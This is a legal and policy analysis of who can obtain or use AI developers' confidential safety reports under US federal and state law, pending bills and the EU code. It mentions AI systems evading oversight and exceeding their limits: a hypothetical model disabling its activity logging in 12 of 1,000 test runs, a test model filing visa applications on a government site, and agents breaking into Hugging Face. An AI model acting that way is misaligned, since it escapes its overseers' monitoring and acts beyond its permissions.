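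If the office refuses or misses its deadline, usually 20 working days, the reporter can sue. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the office must justify each thing it withholds. The company can join the case to defend its secrets and can continue without the government. When the Agriculture Department decided not to appeal in the food stamp case, a grocery trade association took over and won in the Supreme Court.

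A mistaken release may be impossible to undo. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues in *Gun Owners of Am. Inc. v. ATF* (2025) that a D.C. Circuit ruling earlier that year bars judges from ordering people to return records that an agency released by accident.

These lawsuits are slow even when the requester wins. Seife waited more than five and a half years for the appeals court's decision, and Leopold's case is now in its eighth year. The Labor Department was due to start releasing the contractors' reports in February 2026, when the data were six to ten years old, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). A safety report released after such a delay would describe a model its developer had probably replaced several times.

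### California and New York

State agencies follow their own records laws, which matter here because AI developers already have to report to states. Unlike FOIA, California's Public Records Act has no general exemption for confidential business information. A company can claim that a document contains trade secrets, but the state's trade secret privilege does not apply if secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". An agency can also withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

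California's courts have applied that balance to reports about safety. In 1971 an appeals court ruled for a farmworker who wanted to see the pesticide spraying reports that operators had to file with a county. A promise of secrecy also carries less weight in California than under FOIA. In 1983 another appeals court ordered a city to release financial data from its waste collection company, and held that the city's assurances of confidentiality could not turn a public record into a private one. A reporter would therefore have a fair chance of getting the figure of 12 in 1,000 under the Public Records Act alone, but California's AI law exempts some safety reports from that act.

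New York still uses a test like the one the Supreme Court rejected in 2019. Unless a company's information is a trade secret, a state agency can withhold it on business grounds only if disclosure would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position. In 2008 the state's highest court ordered the release of car insurers' reports on their business in each zip code, because the insurers had no specific evidence that rivals could use the reports against them. The company in the example report could probably protect a detailed account of how it tested its model. It would have more trouble protecting the number of failures, unless it could show that rivals could do more with the figure than quote it to customers. A separate exemption for information that could endanger someone's life or safety might cover instructions for making the model switch off its logging.

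## Who inside government may see a report, and what may they use it for?

The imagined federal AI safety office could refuse the reporter's request under a FOIA exemption. Its staff could still give the figure of 12 in 1,000 to a prosecutor or open proceedings against the company, unless another law stopped them. The laws that might stop them mostly restrict disclosure rather than use, and which ones apply depends on how the government got the report.

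### The Trade Secrets Act

The broadest rule is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law codified as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. It covers what federal employees learn from reports that companies file, including trade secrets and a company's "processes, operations, style of work." An employee who reveals such information without legal authority can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year.

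Convictions are hard to get. *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, says the government must prove that the employee knew agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. An official who carelessly forwards a safety report to the wrong person has probably committed no crime. The company could not sue under the Act either, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler* that Congress had not given companies that right.

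In *Chrysler*, the Labor Department also claimed legal authority to disclose under its own rules. The Court held that an agency's rule provides that authority only if Congress gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the proper procedure. The head of a safety office therefore could not authorise a release just by signing a memo, but Congress could do so by writing a sharing clause into the office's statute.

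The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has rules on business information. A company that wants a warning before a FOIA release should mark what it considers confidential, and the markings expire after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period. These rules do not limit what the department's staff may do with the material.

### Agreements with the government's testing centre

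The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine their models, and SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that three more companies joined them in May 2026. The Commerce Department announced the 2024 agreements as memoranda of understanding. The SiliconANGLE article describes what the three companies will share but not the legal form of their agreements.

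The form of contract matters because Congress gave special secrecy to one kind, the cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool resources for research. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 15, §3710a*, government staff must not disclose the partner's confidential business information. A five-year limit applies only to results of the joint research, which the laboratory may keep secret for up to that long if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner.

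The five-year rule could protect test results that the government generates itself. FOIA's business exemption did not cover such results in the hearing aid case. If federal engineers ran the 1,000 tests under a cooperative research agreement, the centre could withhold the results for five years, longer than most models stay in use.

A memorandum of understanding might meet the legal definition of a cooperative research agreement if the two sides actually share staff and equipment, but a company that cares about secrecy should not rely on a court to agree. The Commerce Department has already asked members of its AI safety consortium, a research group founded in 2024, to sign cooperative research agreements. Such agreements would not help much with mandatory reports, because a company that files a report to obey the law is not a research partner.

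### The Defense Production Act

The president can already demand safety reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence. One section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony.

President Biden used that power in an executive order of October 2023. It required developers training models above 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training, security and red-team test results. By January 2024, the White House said the Commerce Department was compelling developers to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

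The revocation ended the duty but left the underlying power in place. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that Trump considers the act and other existing laws enough to deal with threats from AI, while experts warn that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models. A company might object in court that the act concerns industrial capacity, not product safety. The fine for wilfully refusing to report is at most $10,000, which is trivial for an AI developer. However, an individual can also go to prison for up to a year, and a judge can punish anyone who defies a court order.

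If the company asks for confidential treatment, the act's secrecy clause bars officials from publishing or disclosing the information unless the president decides that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The clause gives the company no right to a warning or a hearing first.

The section is less clear on whether officials may pass the information to another agency. From 1953 to 1992 it had a second paragraph, on data that the government's price control office had collected. That paragraph expressly barred disclosure to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The surviving clause doesn't mention other agencies, Congress or the Justice Department. An official could argue that "disclosed" now means disclosed outside the government, and a company could answer that the word also covers disclosure within it.

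The clause could also lapse, because most of the act expires periodically and the section on reports is not among the four exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A stopgap law moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law in early September. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the act to 2031.

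The section lets the president keep demanding information for two years after the act ends, but it does not extend the secrecy clause to match. A company that had already filed would argue that its report became protected at filing and stays protected. If that failed, it could rely on the Trade Secrets Act. Protection from lawsuits for companies that share information about cyberattacks expires on the same day, 11 December, unless Congress acts, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

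The Trump administration has since demanded incident reports without naming the Defense Production Act. In October 2026 Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, which refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cites no statute. The act's secrecy clause covers only information "obtained under this section", so it might not protect a report filed in response to the statement.

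### Where a report goes next

Federal agencies can usually share reports with one another. A law on government paperwork lets an agency pass on information it has collected if no other law forbids it, and the receiving agency's staff then face the same penalties for leaking it. Reports therefore stay fairly confidential when shared within the federal government. But a company may be more worried about the second agency seeing its report than about the public seeing it.

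Curi and colleagues report that one co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving customers, and another is a senior official at the Pentagon, which may be a customer of the reporting company. The force also told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. It did not say what the penalties for late reporting would be, or promise to limit how officials would use what companies told them.

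Staff may also move between offices and take their knowledge with them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Trade Secrets Act would still bind staff who moved to the White House, but FOIA might not apply to their files, since it does not cover the president's immediate staff.

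Prosecutors can generally use what a regulator collects. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Food and Drug Administration sent written questions to a company in a civil case, and the government then prosecuted the company's officers. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions because the government had not brought the civil case solely to gather evidence for a criminal one. The company in the example report should therefore assume that a prosecutor may read its summary. Filing a false summary can itself be a crime.

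Congress is harder to keep out. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize withholding information from Congress, and courts have usually let agencies give business secrets to committees. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves over the company's objection, presuming that the members would treat the estimates responsibly. But if a member reads a secret report aloud at a hearing, the Constitution protects the member from being sued or prosecuted for it. Committees also maintain that they need not respect attorney-client privilege, so they may be able to obtain even document C, the lawyer's assessment of liability.

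A state agency that receives a federal report follows its own state's law. The Trade Secrets Act binds federal employees but not a state attorney general's staff, and records laws such as New York's may protect the company's figures less than FOIA does. A federal office could ask for a written promise of secrecy before sending the report, but state courts do not always honour these promises, as the California waste collection case showed.

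Sharing reports with foreign safety institutes raises the same difficulty. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, with the companies' cooperation. Getting a company's consent is the simplest way to comply with the Trade Secrets Act, and the company can attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the findings to police or competition authorities. Without consent, the American office would need legal authority to share the report and would have to trust a foreign government to protect it.

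### When a plaintiff subpoenas the agency

A plaintiff who can demand the company's records may still want to subpoena the safety office if the company has lost or destroyed its copies, or to prove exactly what the company told the government.

Federal agencies can slow this down. In *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), a prisoner in Illinois subpoenaed FBI records, and an FBI agent refused to produce them because Justice Department rules required a superior's approval. The Supreme Court held that a judge could not punish the agent for obeying those rules. Most departments, including Commerce, now have similar rules. State courts generally cannot enforce subpoenas against federal officials, so a plaintiff in a state lawsuit must first ask the agency and, if it refuses, challenge the refusal in federal court.

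Plaintiffs already in federal court have better prospects in some places than in others. Courts in California and Washington treat the request much like any other demand for evidence. The Ninth Circuit took that approach in 1994, when Exxon wanted to question federal employees in private lawsuits over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The Fourth Circuit asks only whether the agency's refusal was arbitrary, a much easier standard for the agency to meet.

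Neither the FOIA exemptions nor the Trade Secrets Act creates a privilege against discovery, so a plaintiff may still be able to obtain a filed report in a lawsuit. Judges order disclosure, on condition that the plaintiff's lawyers keep the documents confidential, more often than they refuse it. A legislature that wanted to keep the report out of lawsuits would have to say so expressly.

### How wide should a use limit be?

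Unlike these secrecy rules, a use limit can protect the company from fines over what it reports. The narrowest kind bars penalties based only on the report. A wider kind also bars penalties based on derived evidence, meaning anything investigators found because of the report.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the 12 failures in the example report could lead to a $20 million fine. If the company files a vague summary, the office has a 10% chance of discovering the failures anyway. If the company files a candid summary with no use limit, the office will certainly impose the fine. Under the narrow limit, the office has to find other evidence, but it can use the candid summary to decide which files to request, so it succeeds 90% of the time. Under the wide limit, it must prove that it would have found its evidence without the summary, and it succeeds only 5% of the time.

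| Use limit | Expected fine after a vague summary | Expected fine after a candid summary | Effect of candour on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $20 million | Costs $18 million |
| No penalty based only on the report | $2 million | $18 million | Costs $16 million |
| No penalty based on the report or derived evidence | $2 million | $1 million | Saves $1 million |

The narrow limit barely changes the company's incentives, because the office can read the summary, demand document A the next day and base the fine on the raw results. A company that understood this would write almost as vaguely as it would without any limit. A penalty for misleading summaries would discourage such vagueness, but only if the office could recognise a misleading summary.

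The wide limit gives companies a reason to report candidly, but it greatly weakens enforcement. The expected fine for a company that reports its failures drops from $20 million to $1 million, so the threat of a fine gives it little reason to prevent them. If the model later hurts someone, the company can argue that every investigator who had read the summary knew from it where to look for evidence.

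Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra arms scandal, won his appeal with a similar argument. He testified to Congress on television in 1987, under a law that barred prosecutors from using his testimony or anything derived from it. Prosecutors took great care to gather their evidence separately, and a jury later convicted him of three crimes. The D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside in 1990 because trial witnesses might have been influenced by watching him testify, and prosecutors dropped the case. A safety office would find it even harder to keep its sources separate, because the engineers who read a company's reports would probably also inspect its models.

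Until 1970, the Defense Production Act went further and gave immunity from prosecution to people who had to testify after claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. That privilege belongs to individuals, so companies could not get the immunity.

The wording of a use limit also determines whether the office can respond to danger. A ban on penalties would still let the office order the company to repair the safeguard or delay the model's release, but a ban on any regulatory action based on the report would prevent officials from acting on the 12 failures they knew about. A limit that covered only government action would not stop an injured person from suing.

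### A file of unfixed weaknesses

None of these rules stops hackers. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that advises on computer security. The system held chemical plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities and their plans for guarding against attack. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but told the companies that the hackers might have seen them. Congress had let the law behind the chemical security programme expire six months earlier, so the government could no longer enforce the programme but was still storing its sensitive files.

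An AI safety office would hold similar files on several developers. It could leave the most dangerous details, such as how to make a model switch off its logging, with each developer and have its inspectors read them there. The Defense Production Act might help, because it lets a company keep its original records on its own premises if it gives the government a certified copy or the two agree on a statement of what the records contain. An agreed statement would keep dangerous instructions out of government files, but the office would have less to work from if the developer later changed or lost its records.

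The government can also classify the findings and store them on better-protected networks. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for assessing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Even officials need a security clearance and a work-related reason to read classified findings. A state regulator or a hospital's security team would usually have neither, even if the findings described a weakness in a model they were using.

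## What do American AI laws and bills protect, and what do they leave exposed?

California's frontier AI law exempts developers' confidential filings from public records requests but does not keep them out of court. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would protect outside verifiers' reports from FOIA more clearly than developers' own reports. Neither contains a use limit or a non-waiver clause like the one in banking law.

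### What developers file in California

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

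SB 53 requires an incident report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company in the example report could meet these requirements without disclosing the figure of 12 in 1,000. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be hard to prove that a phrase as vague as "isolated logging irregularities" was misleading.

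The company might not have to file an incident report. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Switching off a log may not be deceptive, and 12 cases in a test may not show that much risk. If the company also uses the model for its own work, the finding would fit better in the quarterly summary.

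In California, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen must be reported only if someone is killed or injured. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, probably because of the death-or-injury requirement.

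### How far California's secrecy goes

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports, internal-use assessments, and employee warnings made under the law's whistleblower provisions. To withhold them, the state does not have to weigh the public interest or show that release would hurt the company's business. The legislature said it exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

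The exemption may not cover a company that reports more than it has to. It applies to "a report of a critical safety incident", and a journalist could argue that a report of something less serious is not one. If OpenAI had told California about the Hugging Face breach anyway, the office might have had to rely on the Public Records Act's general balancing test. The same doubt applies to a company's answers to the office's follow-up questions and to reports of incidents involving less powerful models, which the law encourages but does not require. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to report only what the law clearly demands.

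Like a FOIA exemption, this exemption lets the office refuse a request for a report but does not stop it from publishing one voluntarily. SB 53 comes closer to imposing a duty of secrecy for reports about internal use, because the office must take all necessary precautions to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law has no such rule for reports of incidents involving a model that customers were using.

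The public will get some information from the incident reports. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. Anonymising the report will do little to hide companies' identities because so few companies build frontier models. If the office reports two incidents in a year and a newspaper has already covered one, readers may be able to guess which company was involved in the other. The office could prevent this by giving less detail, but that would make the report less useful to other developers trying to avoid the same failure.

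### Copies outside the state office

The office or the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They need not warn the developer, get its consent or ask the recipient to promise secrecy. Internal-use summaries are not on the list of documents they may transmit. Together with the need-to-know rule, this omission suggests that the Legislature did not intend the summaries to be passed on.

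A report's protection changes when a copy goes to another government body. The California Legislature is subject to its own open records law, with its own exemptions, rather than the Public Records Act. A copy sent to a federal agency is subject to FOIA. Only a federal statute can create a FOIA exemption, so SB 53 cannot, and the agency would have to rely on the existing exemption for confidential business information. The developer could point out that it keeps the findings private and that California received them under a secrecy rule. It is uncertain whether a state's assurance of secrecy counts, because the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on food stamp data concerned a promise from the federal government.

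Developers may also stop reporting to the state office. SB 53 lets the office designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if the rule's standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses the substitute can report only to the federal government, although breaking the federal rule would still violate California law. The conditions for designation cover what developers must report and whether the rule addresses catastrophic risk, but they don't require equal confidentiality. A company that uses the substitute to avoid a second filing could therefore lose the state's express exemption.

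### What a Californian plaintiff could still get

SB 53 does not mention legal privilege, discovery or the use of reports as evidence. The Public Records Act expressly does not affect litigants' discovery rights, so an exemption from that act does not block a plaintiff's demand for documents. Someone hurt by the model in the example report could ask the company for its filed summary, the raw results (document A) and the engineer's memo (document B).

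The state office has a little more protection than the company. California's evidence code lets a public agency resist disclosing information it acquired in confidence. Unless another law forbids disclosure, the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the needs of justice. The privilege belongs to the government, so the company could not use it to withhold its own copy of the same report.

SB 53 also doesn't limit what the state may do with a report. The attorney general can read the reports and is the only one who can sue for penalties under the law, which run up to $1 million per violation. A large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, so a candid report could prove that it did not, although a dangerous finding is not in itself a violation. If the framework promised working activity logs on every released model, the 12 failures and the engineer's memo would be good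 evidence for the state. A company can reduce that risk by promising less in its framework, which would leave the public with weaker commitments and the regulator with less to enforce.

### New York's deadline and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. By then, a company will often know what happened but not why. The short deadline may produce plainer reports, since lawyers have less time to edit them, or less complete ones that the company fills in later.

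The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. State banking law keeps the department's bank examination reports secret, but it does not cover AI developers. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets an agency withhold whatever another statute specifically exempts. For anything the RAISE Act does not exempt this way, the department would usually have to rely on the state's competitive-injury test, which would probably not protect a simple count of failures.

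Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit, which produces findings the company did not write and working papers that a plaintiff could seek. Illinois has long protected what clients tell certified public accountants in confidence, but an AI safety auditor will usually be an engineer, and the courts are unlikely to extend the accountants' rule to engineers. Illinois's records law protects business information that a developer gives the state only if the developer claimed confidentiality when it supplied the information and disclosure would cause competitive harm. A developer that forgets to mark a document as confidential could therefore lose protection it might otherwise have had.

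### What the FRONTIER Act would exempt from FOIA

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to receive reports from developers. Under Section 4, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers would also send a summary of internal-use risks every three months. Section 5 would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed independent verifier. The verifier would assess their safety work at least every six months and send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.

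The bill would require reports of some incidents that California's law leaves out, including loss of control or theft of a model's weights when nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified. The government would therefore hold more reports about near misses, which are useful for preventing accidents but embarrassing to the companies that file them.

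Section 5(r) exempts the verifiers' assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA. Section 4, which covers developers' incident reports, has no such exemption. Developers would submit these reports "confidentially", and the Under Secretary would have to restrict access to staff who need to know, but a journalist could still request them under FOIA. The journalist could argue that Congress left out the exemption on purpose, since it wrote one in the next section.

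The Under Secretary would probably respond by claiming the exemption for confidential business information. The word "confidentially" would help, because courts look for that kind of government assurance. The need-to-know rule might also help, because the Under Secretary could argue that it prohibits release and so removes the need to show foreseeable harm. The company would have a reasonable chance of secrecy but no certainty, and it would have to decide how frankly to write long before a judge ruled.

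Section 5(r) of the FRONTIER Act has a smaller flaw. Since 2009, Congress has required new secrecy statutes to cite section 552(b)(3) of title 5, but section 5(r) exempts the verifiers' reports from "section 552", which is FOIA as a whole. Courts would have more reason to excuse this omission than the one in the gun-tracing statute that divided the appeals courts, because the FRONTIER Act expressly exempts the reports from FOIA, and a judge would have to ignore that plain language to order their release. But a requester in the Ninth Circuit, which applied the citation rule strictly, would still have a respectable argument, which the drafters could remove by adding the citation.

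The exemption also covers only what a company or verifier discloses to the Under Secretary under section 5. If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the bill does not clearly exempt that warning. The Justice Department can also request a verifier's supporting materials directly, and section 5(r) may not apply to them if the Under Secretary never received them. In both cases the government would have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions, including the one for law enforcement records.

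### What the public would see

The bill would require developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. The very largest developers would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's report within 30 days of receiving it. If the 1,000 test runs were part of a catastrophic risk assessment, the company might have to publish the figure of 12 on its own website.

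The bill would let developers black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, much as SB 53 does for the documents it makes them publish. The bill would also let them black out their "risk-prevention mechanisms". This is sensible if the term means details that would help someone defeat a safeguard. But a broad reading could cover almost everything in the example report, since the activity log and the safeguard that failed are both meant to prevent risk. The company might black out the engineer's opinion that the safeguard is inadequate, although that opinion would give an attacker little help.

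A company may redact verifiers' reports only as far as reasonably necessary. This limit is stricter than the one in Section 4, which doesn't include that wording. In both cases, the company must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why.

The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can also request a review of any redaction in a verifier's report that they think is too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified, and may read the full report privately to do so. Journalists, customers and injured people cannot request a review, though they could try to persuade a state attorney general to request one. The bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction unjustified. Presumably the developer must publish a corrected version, because failing to publish a properly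 redacted report carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The developers' own section 4 reports get no such review. But a developer that redacts one must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, whereas SB 53 requires the developer only to keep the removed material for five years. The federal rule would let an official check the redactions, but would also put the most sensitive passages into government files without the FOIA exemption that section 5 provides.

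The drafting is inconsistent on the yearly compliance audits that large developers must commission. One provision gives the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, but the general rule on redactions seems to require a full copy. The Under Secretary could perhaps settle this by regulation.

An emergency could make more information public. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, starting with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of that order within three days but would not have to publish it. A final order would have to describe the practices or circumstances that created the risk, and the Secretary would have to publish it with any necessary redactions.

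### Fifty possible recipients

Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries. Participating attorneys general could also receive verifiers' reports, though the bill is unclear about which version. One clause has the developer send them the redacted copy, and another lets them opt in to receive the reports that verifiers submit, which are unredacted. Only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General have an express right to see the full report and its supporting materials.

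This sharing would let states act if the federal government did nothing. A participating attorney general could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day if a developer failed to report or to comply with its own safety framework. But FOIA does not apply to states, so even the exemption for verifiers' reports would not protect the states' copies. The Under Secretary may write rules for sending the reports securely, but the bill doesn't require the states to keep them secret.

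A company might object because each additional office that receives a report adds to the risk of disclosure. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 attorneys general opt in and each office has a 2% chance of disclosing a particular report through a records request, a court filing or a leak. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one office discloses it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. In the earlier example of a $2 million test, the company stopped testing once that chance passed 20%. The states could reduce the risk by agreeing to the same secrecy rules, but as the bill stands, a requester could choose the state with the weakest rules.

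### Verifiers who can ask for privileged documents

The bill has no provision on legal privilege. This omission matters more because a very large developer must give its verifier unredacted records and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment, with no exception for legal advice. If the verifier asked for document C, the lawyer's assessment of liability, the company could reply that an engineer doesn't need it to judge a safeguard. That would usually be right, but the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access, and a company that wrongly withholds information faces the daily penalty, which could reach $30 million after 30 days.

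If the company gave in, a plaintiff would argue that it had waived the privilege by showing document C to an outsider. The company would answer that the law compelled it, but most federal courts take a strict approach to compulsion, so that answer is risky unless the company objected first. The company might also lose privilege over other documents, because Rule 502's limit on how far a waiver spreads may not apply to a disclosure to a licensed verifier, which is a private organisation.

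People could sue the verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed only if the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The verifier wouldn't have to hand over documents in such a case until it had a chance to seek dismissal. This should encourage verifiers to write frankly, since a mistaken opinion would not bankrupt them, but it would also leave injured people with one fewer party to claim from.

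The immunity gives the verifier a defence to lawsuits, but it probably would not stop a plaintiff suing the developer from subpoenaing the verifier for evidence. Verifiers and developers would have to keep each full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Plaintiffs would therefore have a better record to ask for than they do now, and a company's lawyers would want to control what went into it.

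The table compares the confidential filings in California with the equivalent federal ones.

| Document | Records exemption | Non-waiver clause | Use limit | Onward sharing | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Yes, under state law | None | None | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| California internal-use summary | Yes, under state law | None | None | None listed | None required |
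| FRONTIER Act incident report | Only FOIA's general exemptions | None | None | Participating state attorneys general | Anonymised yearly report to Congress from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act internal-use summary | Only FOIA's general exemptions | None | None | Participating state attorneys general | None required |
| FRONTIER Act verifier's report | Yes, but without the citation to section 552(b)(3) | None | None | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

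### If Congress replaced the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targets. A state could argue from the word "new" that duties already in force may continue, though a court might give weight to the sponsors' stated purpose.

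If the state laws were preempted, a developer's incident reports would go to a federal office and lose the express exemption from public disclosure that California gives them. Injured people could still bring ordinary negligence claims, because the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone and do not target AI developers. The same plaintiffs could therefore still demand documents A and B, and the developer would be less sure of keeping its filings from the press.

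Congress is still some way from deciding on the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026 and the House referred it to two committees the same day. On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated summary, with the full text to follow. The drafters could still add the missing exemption and citation.

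On the same day, three other members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would set minimum requirements and let states go further. That would preserve California's exemption, but a developer might then have to describe the same incident to several governments, each with its own secrecy rules, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use any differences between the developer's accounts.

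Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in the U.S. House, would have developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The White House is setting up incident reporting before Congress passes any of these bills. After it demanded immediate incident reports in October, its task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Until Congress acts, a developer that reports through that process will have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, the Trade Secrets Act and whatever protections the government agrees to in writing.

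## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom answer the same questions?

The European Union requires developers to report far more to their regulator than California does, and the officials who receive the reports must protect the business secrets in them. The United Kingdom relies on agreements under which its AI Security Institute tests companies' models. English courts accept selective waiver, which they call limited waiver. Most American courts reject it.

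### What a developer tells the AI Office

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed.

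The code's safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a company to send a Model Report to the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all test results that help explain the model's systemic risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. It must also describe the safeguards' limitations. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only if a national security law requires it.

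These rules would require the company to disclose most of what matters in the example report. Loss of control is on the code's list of systemic risks, so the company would have to report that its model switched off its logging in 12 of 1,000 runs. Describing this as "isolated logging irregularities" would not be enough. The company would also have to explain the safeguard's weakness, which is the substance of document B, but it would not have to attach the engineer's memo.

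A Model Report must also contain at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five runs out of 1,000 would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the 12 failures. But the company must add any run that materially helps explain a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. A sample of 200 runs would have about a 93% chance of including at least one failure. An official could then catch a company that had left the failures out, provided the company had chosen the samples at random.

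Incident reports have separate deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause. Unlike California's law, the code does not require death or injury before a company has to report a cyberattack by its model.

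The code also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not limit how the report may be used, and the Commission can still fine the company for what the report reveals. The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

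### What the AI Office can demand

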